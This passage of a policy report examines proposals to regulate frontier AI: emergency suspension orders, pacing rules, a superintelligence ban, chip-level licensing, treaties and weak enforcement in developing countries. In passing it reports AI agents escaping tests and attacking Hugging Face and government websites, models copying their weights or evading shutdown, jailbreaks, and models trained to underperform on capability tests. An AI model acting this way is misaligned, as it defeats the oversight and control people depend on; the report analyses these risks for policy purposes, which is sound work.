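|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce secretary | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, with court review of a final order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk on a similar scale from three named dangers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; loss of control; hiding capabilities or evading shutdown |

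The grounds for a suspension matter as much as who orders it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the FRONTIER Act would have allowed a suspension only if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, although OpenAI would still have had to report the incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The Kill Switch Act lists loss of control as a possible trigger in itself, so officials could have stopped the models without predicting 50 deaths. That would help officials act on early warnings but also give them many more occasions to intervene.

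Lieu and Moran would also make companies build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. In June, Anthropic could already switch off a whole model, but it could not separate the users covered by the order from everyone else. Requiring companies to be able to restrict particular functions or groups of users would make smaller interventions possible. The requirement would have to include cloud companies that resell access, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable.

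A shutdown system needs protection too, because a hacker who gained control of it could cut off every customer at once, including hospitals and power companies. If a model had already copied its weights to a computer outside the company, the company's shutdown system would not affect that copy.

### Speed and the risk of arbitrary use

Officials need to act quickly when waiting could be disastrous, even if their evidence is poor. Suppose suspending a model costs the company and its customers $50 million a day. Officials think there is a 1% chance that a reported danger is real, and if it is, each day of continued access will do $10 billion of damage on average. The expected damage is $100 million a day, so they should suspend the model immediately. If a week of testing cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day and they should lift the order.

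The figures are invented, but they show why a weak case can justify a short order and not a long one. They also show why only the extra damage that the model makes possible should count. If criminals can do the same thing with a dozen other models, suspending one prevents very little. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on this basis, by asking how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could find the technique. These are the right criteria for an emergency order, but the Commerce Department should set the scores, because Anthropic would benefit from a lenient scale. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would have scored low on how far it took attackers beyond existing tools.

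The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *The Fable Fiasco* that all software has vulnerabilities that need repair. A government that suspended a model whenever somebody found a vulnerability in it would soon suspend every model. Kessler's bureau did not do that, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. This unequal treatment makes the June order look arbitrary.

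Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon adds to the suspicion. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Judge Rita Lin called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

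That ruling shows that officials can misuse a national security power against an AI company, and that a judge who sees the record can detect the misuse. It does not show that the Commerce Department also meant to punish Anthropic. Commerce is a different department and had a specific report of a jailbreak, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly.

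Anthropic's draft offers the best protection against this, since the government would have to show a judge its evidence first. Going to court may cause less delay than expected. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. If those rules applied, the government could get an order within hours when it had a convincing case. It would have more trouble getting one for a danger that its experts suspected but could not yet demonstrate.

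The FRONTIER Act is faster but keeps courts out for longer than necessary. A judge could review a provisional order in its first week while the order stayed in force, so the review need not delay the emergency response. Judges might end some orders too soon because the evidence was still incomplete, but the law should address that risk with a lenient standard of proof for the first week or two rather than by excluding the courts for up to 45 days. Early review would also make the law more likely to survive a challenge under *Freedman v. Maryland* if a court treated a model as speech.

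Foreign customers also care about this. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in July to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the June shutdown angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A published procedure with a time limit would give customers a better idea of when to expect a shutdown and how long it might last, though the American government would still have the power to switch off a model.

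### Why no order can recall an open-weight model

These orders work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, and that control ends once the weights are public. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. The Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its release, which was very fast for a government. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, people in dozens of countries could have had copies by then.

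An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted together with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its output. But it would still not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and runs them at home, because that person is not acting together with the developer. Even if Congress made possession illegal, the police would have to find each copy, and American law would have little effect on copies abroad.

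Export controls are no better suited to the task. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that once a model is published, nobody can practically contain its worldwide distribution.

An order could still do some good. The developer would have to remove its download page and stop offering the model as an online service. Large websites and cloud companies might also stop hosting the model, which would inconvenience casual users and slow its spread, though a determined criminal group would already have a copy. The order could also do harm if it stopped the developer from publishing corrections for law-abiding users.

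The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers planned releases of weights that present an imminent risk, but its time limits suit closed models better. If an order against a closed model lapses too early, the secretary can issue another one when new evidence appears. That may be too late for weights, because the developer can publish them as soon as the first order lapses, and a later order can't undo the release.

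## Controls on training, internal use and chips, and proposals for a ban

An emergency order can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but a model can cause serious harm before its developer publishes it. A thief could copy it, it could break out of a test, or the developer could use it to build a much stronger successor. People who expect AGI soon therefore want governments to control training and internal use as well as release.

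### Why release may be too late

A ban on releasing a model gives no protection if a spy copies the unreleased model's weights. Westover adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that a company's training methods are also worth stealing. A thief who learned them could build a dangerous model that the company had decided not to build.

AI agents have already broken out of tests, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) note in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that models still in development or testing also attacked government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and a legal duty to report incidents doesn't help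 until the company notices them.

The danger from a stronger successor depends on how much of the research AI can do. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that a model could do all of that work without people. Amodei said in November that models cannot do this yet but could in the near future (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the change to help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

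Suppose that researchers need 12 months to produce each new generation of models without AI help. If the current model cuts that to six months, the next one to three months and the one after that to six weeks, three generations would take ten and a half months instead of three years. A regulator that waited for a yearly product launch would miss two of them. METR's finding is evidence for the first halving. Nobody knows whether the later halvings would follow, because researchers might run short of computing power or good ideas.

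### Amodei's five principles

Amodei used to see little point in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can, so he now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation to support this forecast.

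The September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the domestic part into a five-element outline for Congress. The duties would apply only to frontier companies.

**Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that each assessment would cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), monitoring and security. California's SB 53 requires only periodic summaries of any assessments a company has made of internal use. An assessment before training can only be a forecast, because there is no model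 to test yet, but officials could check whether the company's computers are secure enough to hold the model.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the duty but thinks an unwilling company could probably satisfy any version of it with paperwork. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy as its real one.

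Amodei proposes that government agencies or licensed organisations test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his proposal to let the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk. Blocking sales alone would leave companies much of the incentive to build such models, because they would still gain a good deal by using them for research. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

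**Evaluators inside companies.** Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so that they could see whether a company follows the practices it describes. Rules on internal use depend heavily on this access, because outsiders otherwise see little of that use. Anthropic has already let METR in, but thezvi says the laboratories have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic, for commercial reasons, withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. The public therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning. A law could let evaluators send their complete report to a regulator.

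A proposed speed limit on self-improvement would require a company that trained a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. With a 60-day wait, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it for capabilities research until 30 April, so testers would have two months to find problems first.

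The wait would slow progress less than its length suggests, because the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, far short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on all the forecasting model's guesses about how AI speeds up research, but the reason for the small effect is sound as long as the company's previous model is nearly as good as its new one.

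The rule also needs a definition of "much more capable". A company could make five modest upgrades, each just below the threshold, and never have to wait. The exemption for safety research is hard to police because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

**Progress tied to safeguards.** Congress could cap the computing power available for AI research, or block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down (ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026)). An agency such as CAISI would set them. He proposes no values for the thresholds, though Diario TI reports that he welcomed OpenAI's suggestion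 of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common scale. Perplexity would help an agency compare models' general ability, but not judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and companies would probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a danger threshold to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. An agency could allow for this by setting the thresholds well below the dangerous level, but auditors would still have no convincing way to show that a model above them is safe. A compute cap has the advantage here because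 it doesn't require anyone to prove safety.

### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 further staff are moving to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

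Anthropic has lobbied for less than the essay proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, notes in comments reprinted by Common Dreams (2026) that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its October draft. That draft would limit the government's blocking power to imminent risks and override some state laws. The essay proposes a lower bar, "unacceptable risk", and a federal law that leaves states mostly free to go further. It also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

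### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to outlaw superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

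Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules and a procedure for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar say this is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

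What the ban covers depends largely on the first definition. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people in one field after another. If "human" means a typical adult and a dozen kinds of office work make a broad range, the ban could cover models that millions of people use today, and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. If it means the best human expert in nearly every field, developers could go much further before breaking the law. With 20 years in prison at stake, a court would want the statute to make clear which meaning applies. The sponsors announced the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September without its full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its support as unclear.

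The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is harder to apply because it is difficult to imagine a safe test of whether a system can overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer that from narrower abilities such as hacking and deception.

One advantage of a ban over Amodei's outline is that it doesn't rely on auditors to decide, under commercial pressure, whether a superintelligence is safe enough to build. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Amodei argues that pausing is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi asks him whether he would support a pause that included every country. If so, his objection is mainly about enforcement; otherwise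 it rests on his confidence in safety, which thezvi says the essay doesn't explain.

Even a milder bill might not become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes, and that supporters would then need the votes to override the veto.

### The view that both go too far

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects both nationalisation and a licensing system like the FDA's. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that the industry and its opponents would both put pressure on an agency that could grant licences. But he accepts that leaving AI alone is unlikely to work, and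 wants private organisations to do much of the checking. His argument is stronger against Amodei's outline than against ordinary licensing, because an agency that could also stop training and internal use would control a company's research as well as its products.

Others doubt the danger itself. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its large economic and social effects to take decades because businesses adopt new tools slowly. It argues that drastic controls would do more harm than good, and that governments should make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. The essay distinguishes progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI, so METR's finding about faster research doesn't refute it. But agents that no business had adopted attacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to AI at work,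 but much less protection from an accident inside a laboratory.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies. It concedes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. If the article is right, the case for a permanent ban on superintelligence is weaker, but strict containment during training and testing is still justified, because it is an ordinary safety measure that biological laboratories already use.

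### Why chips are easier to count than models

A person can copy a model in hours and hide it on a drive. Nobody can copy an advanced AI chip, only a few companies can manufacture one, and large training runs need thousands of them. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at best and a training run uses 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

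A company that wanted to finish the training run in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would use 45 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Someone with 1,000 chips would need about eight years. Faster chips and better training methods reduce these numbers, so hardware controls work best on the largest runs.

The United States already restricts chip exports to China. Amodei proposes tightening those controls and blocking Chinese companies from renting data centres remotely. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards against AI's dangers. The bill would limit growth in computing capacity, but companies could keep training on the chips they already had.

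### A licence inside the chip

A more precise method would put the rule into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a security system for AI chips that could enforce many different rules. A renewable licence for large training runs might work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which can read all the data and instructions going in and out.
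2. During training, the guarantee processors in a data centre exchange signed messages and add up the operations.
3. Before the total passes the legal limit, they check for a licence with the regulator's digital signature and an expiry date.
4. If the licence is missing or out of date, they block that training run. Smaller jobs continue.

If somebody opens the case, the system erases the secret keys that the chip uses to sign its messages. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might need a software update about every three months and would stop the AI chip if it didn't get one. Regulators could use these updates to fix security faults or change the limit without replacing hardware.

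In April 2025 this was still only a design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they listed several unsolved problems and expected early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. Nvidia's chips already had some of the necessary encryption, but not for jobs spread across many chips, which is how companies train frontier models. The case would also have to withstand attack by a government that had physical possession of the chip and years to work on it. The rule would not apply to ordinary chips already in data centres, so a licensing system would need either a long transition or a way to retire them.

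Counting operations is much easier for guarantee processors than measuring how dangerous a model is. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could test a model during training and halt the training if the model became too capable, which would suit Amodei's thresholds. They also warn that developers might train a model to do badly on those tests, and that detecting this without exposing the developer's secrets is very difficult.

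A government in a dispute with a company could refuse to renew the company's licence. This would be harder to resist than a letter from the Commerce Department because the company's computers would stop working. A country that controlled the updates could do the same to its allies' data centres, and a hacker who stole the signing keys might do it to everyone. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone inspect the design and would keep the tamper response separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But whoever controls the updates could still disable a chip by withholding them for three months.

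Two of their other ideas would help more. The hardware could permanently allow certain kinds of work, so that a hospital's computers would keep running even if a developer lost its licence. A group of states could also hold joint power to change the rules, so that no government could switch off another's chips on its own. Joint control would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real emergency.

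### Agreements between states

The international commitments made so far bind states to very little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A government can decide that testing is not appropriate and still keep its promise.

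Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework would bind a state only if negotiations produced a treaty and that state joined it. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could prevent one country from mistaking another's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it would not restrict AI research.

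A shared limit would need verification, because each side would fear that the other was cheating. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors visit each other's bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Inspectors could not confirm that a government had deleted a model the way they could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, so an AI treaty would probably have to rely on counting chips.

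Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10^27 operations to train a model. Each would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would compare the chips there with manufacturers' sales records. Guarantee processors could then certify, without revealing the exact computation or the company's methods, that no run on those chips had passed the limit. Otherwise, a country might have to show its rival how its best models work to prove that it had obeyed. The chips could also block any larger run unless both governments approved it.

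The agreement's weak point is undeclared chips. If a country owned two million chips and hid 2% of them, those 40,000 would take about two years to perform 10^27 operations, the agreed limit, on the earlier assumptions. Inspectors could therefore miss 2% of the chips and still have a good chance of detecting a violation in time, through electricity records, satellite images or a whistleblower. If better training methods forced the two governments to lower the limit to 10^26, the hidden chips could reach it in about 72 days.

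## Developing countries: laws without the means to enforce them

Few governments have a frontier training run to inspect or a large AI developer to license. In most developing countries, regulators deal with AI where people use it, such as in a lender's credit-scoring software, a hospital's diagnostic tool or a police force's facial recognition. Several of these countries have proposed strict rules for such systems but have little money and few specialists to enforce them.

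### Four proposals

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is mainly about electronic contracts and paperless government, but it would also set the country's first rules specifically for AI. According to iAfrica's *Nigeria Moves to Approve Landmark Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, developers would need a licence or registration before deploying an AI system in Nigeria. Systems used in public administration, finance, automated decision-making and surveillance would need annual audits. The National Information Technology Development Agency could demand information and block systems it considered unsafe. The maximum fine would be 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of the provider's annual revenue. The 2% is the larger amount for any company with annual revenue above 500 million naira (about $350,000).

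The bill has moved slowly since it entered the Senate in July 2024. Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* reported in April 2026 that it had completed only its first reading in the House of Representatives. In July the chairman of the Senate's technology committee said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks (Okonji, 2026, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*). By early December there was no sign that it had become law.

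Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an AI commissioner, who would sort systems into four classes of risk. Companies and public bodies would have to assess the risks and human rights effects of any high-risk system, such as one used in health care, farming, finance or employment, before deploying it. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) explains that the commissioner would review these assessments for public-sector systems and keep a public register of all high-risk systems. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without an assessment could face a fine of up to KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

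The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that members thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of the market. Many of those developers are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have no legal department. The committee wants a national AI policy to come before legislation. The Senate listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November but had not published the outcome by 1 December, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026).

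Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. That version would ban some uses, add duties for high-risk systems and have the existing data protection authority coordinate the other regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) described Brazil as still legislating, but ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

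Bangladesh released a national AI policy in early 2026. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a national language model and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. A policy does not bind companies until a law gives it force, and in April the bodies were still proposals. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), written by two former Bangladeshi civil servants, points out that the government's main databases cannot yet exchange data.

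### Plans and budgets

Chowdhury and Das found the same pattern in other countries, where governments had announced a new body and then not opened it.

| Country | Plan | Promised body | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Strategy launched in 2020 | AI Ethics Council | Did not exist |
| Rwanda | Policy approved in April 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Not yet open |
| Ghana | Strategy launched in October 2023, approved by the cabinet in February 2026 | Responsible AI Office | Did not exist |

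Rwanda's policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. By 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6% of the total. Rwanda may have found more money since then, but not enough to open the office by April 2026.

Kenya put the cost of its 2025–2030 AI strategy at KSh 152 billion (roughly $1.2 billion), an average of KSh 30.4 billion a year. Kimumwe, of the African digital policy group CIPESA, found no line for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. The budget allocates KSh 8.6 billion to the whole information technology sector, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Even if all of that went to the strategy, it would still be more than 70% short of the average yearly cost.

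Enforcement costs less than these totals, which cover much more than regulators. Kenya's strategy also includes infrastructure, research and training. A hypothetical Kenyan AI regulator that employed 30 specialists at an assumed salary of $40,000 a year, and spent as much again on computers, travel and legal work, would cost $2.4 million a year, about 1% of what the strategy needs. A government that can't afford its whole AI strategy may still be able to afford a regulator if it funds that first.

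Kenya's AI bill doesn't guarantee funding for the commissioner who would enforce it. The commissioner's office would depend on money from the National Assembly, grants, donations and whatever it earned from its own work. Lyla Latif of the University of Nairobi calls this "entirely inadequate" for an office that must assess AI across the whole economy, investigate complaints and run national education programmes (Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*). By comparison, Kenya's central bank, which supervises a single sector, has a budget of billions of shillings.

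### Staff, overlapping powers and political control

Even with more money, regulators would not immediately have staff who can examine an AI system. In Bangladesh, new regulatory bodies usually start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed National Data Governance Authority to begin with about a dozen, most with no background in machine learning. An official who learns to audit a model may return to the old ministry or leave for a company that pays more. Officials from 12 African countries who met in Nairobi in March 2026 also named skills shortages and emigration among their common problems, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*.

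A country can also have many regulators and leave it unclear which one is responsible. Rwanda's policy gives implementation to the Responsible AI Office, ethical guidelines to the utilities regulator and data protection to the cybersecurity authority. Ethiopia divides the work between an AI institute, a ministry and several sector regulators. In Kenya, the technology ministry has drafted its own policy, with separate oversight structures, while the Senate considers the bill. The data protection authority published draft guidance on AI in July (Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*).

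Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board has had rules for medical software since February 2026, with four classes based on the software's medical purpose and the seriousness of the patient's condition. The AI Bill also has four classes, but bases them on potential harm to health, safety, rights and society. The Standard's *What AI Bill and PPB Software Device Rules Mean for Healthcare businesses* explains that a clinic that wants to use software to read X-rays would have to work out and document the software's class under each system separately. The bill would let the commissioner delegate powers to an existing regulator, which could remove this duplication, but Latif notes that the bill has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the commissioner and that regulator.

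Overlap between agencies burdens the state too. If three agencies each need someone who understands machine learning and the country can recruit only two such people, at least one agency will have to rely on what companies tell it.

Political control is a separate weakness, and a larger budget could make it worse. Kimumwe observes that many African data protection regulators answer to political appointees instead of parliament, and lack independent control of their money and decisions. Kenya's bill is better in some ways, because an independent commission would shortlist candidates for commissioner and parliament would have to approve the president's choice. Latif thinks this would protect the office from interference. But the president could remove the commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that include incompetence, after hearing the commissioner's defence.

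The risk grows when a regulator can pursue only a few of the people who break the law, because someone must then choose whom to pursue. A commissioner who could lose the job has reason to avoid the government's allies. Kenya's bill would make it a crime to distribute AI-generated images of people without their consent if the images are likely to cause misinformation. Kenya holds elections in 2027, and a weak regulator that applied this rule only to the opposition would do more damage than one that never applied it.

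### Rules written for Europe

Kenya's bill aims to align the country with international standards, including the EU's AI Act, according to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. Copying existing rules gives legislators wording that other people have already argued over, and lets a local company that sells to Europe follow similar rules in both places. But the EU's Act depends on other institutions, such as standards bodies to define adequate accuracy and outside organisations to test for it. If a country copies the Act's duties but lacks those institutions, companies have to guess what the duties mean.

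Foreign companies can influence the rules too. Chowdhury and Das report that Google, which sells cloud computing, committed $2.1 million to the development of Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy drew on a Google report recommending that the country put its computing in the cloud. The advice may still be sound, but a government with few experts of its own will find it harder to judge.

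The EU has an AI Office of around 140 people and has enforced a strong data protection law since 2018, yet by the August 2025 deadline only eight of its 27 member states had formally named the national bodies that would enforce its AI law. Missed deadlines are therefore poor evidence that a country is too weak to regulate AI.

When the standards and authorities weren't ready, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. That response is more useful to other countries than the EU's timetable. Nigeria or Kenya could write into the law from the start that the duty to obtain a licence begins only when the licensing office has staff and has published its criteria. Companies would then not break the law merely because no one was there to accept their applications.

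Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, which compares AI governance in 40 countries and in which high-income countries score over 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on their capacity to put regulation into practice. The index combines several dozen indicators of a country's AI development, its governance environment, its policies and their effectiveness. The gap is a rough measure because it depends on which indicators the designers chose and how they weighted them, and it does not mean that a middle-income regulator catches 40% fewer violations. The comparison also leaves out the poorest countries, which are probably further behind.

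### What Nigerian lawyers think

Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers whether their institutions were ready to govern AI. They invited a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the bar between 2005 and 2007 to complete an online questionnaire, and 27 did so between February and June 2024. In December 2024 they held a discussion with seven lawyers from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies. They then grouped the answers by theme.

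Most participants thought that existing law was inadequate and doubted that regulators understood the technology. One wrote, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." In the discussion group, a lawyer at a financial technology company said the company depended heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another worked for a multinational that had taken its AI policy from the foreign parent company without adapting it to Nigeria. The group's seven members scored their own knowledge of AI between 4 and 9. Several wanted foreign rules adapted to local conditions, and one suggested starting with less critical sectors before moving to sensitive work such as insurance claims.

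The study records informed opinion and does not measure what regulators can do. Fewer than 7% of the invited lawyers replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried or interested. Most worked in cities and for companies. Okoro and colleagues did not set out to sample regulators, who could have described their own staff and budgets. They call the questionnaires interviews, but they could not ask follow-up questions on a written form. The answers also predate Nigeria's 2025 strategy. The remarks from the discussion group deserve the most weight because those lawyers were describing their own companies.

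### Why South Africa withdrew its policy

South Africa has more money and stronger institutions than most of its neighbours, but its draft AI policy cited sources that did not exist. Readers found the false citations, which an AI system had apparently invented, after the government published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 26 April and said the citations had compromised its credibility. The department suspended four officials while it investigated.

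The South African draft had passed an impact assessment, a review by senior officials from across the government and a cabinet decision, but apparently nobody at any stage had looked up its references. This lapse matters for enforcement because an AI regulator's staff would spend much of their time reading assessments that companies had written, perhaps also with AI. Like Bangladesh's policy, the draft proposed seven new bodies, including a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, and each would have needed people who check documents carefully.

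The episode also shows some strength in South Africa's institutions. The chairwoman of the responsible parliamentary committee publicly demanded that the minister withdraw the draft, and he did so within a day. The country's data protection law, which already limits automated decisions about people, remains in force.

### The case that African rules are stronger than they look

Arthur Sidney, an American lawyer who works on technology policy, thinks people who count only AI statutes miss most of the regulation. In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (2026), he argues that laws on personal data, automated decisions, cybersecurity and government purchasing already determine what AI systems may do in many African countries. Some of these laws address automated decisions more explicitly than American law does. T&Legal's *Governing Intelligence* (2026) describes how Nigeria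 relies on its national strategy and on existing laws such as its 2023 data protection act.

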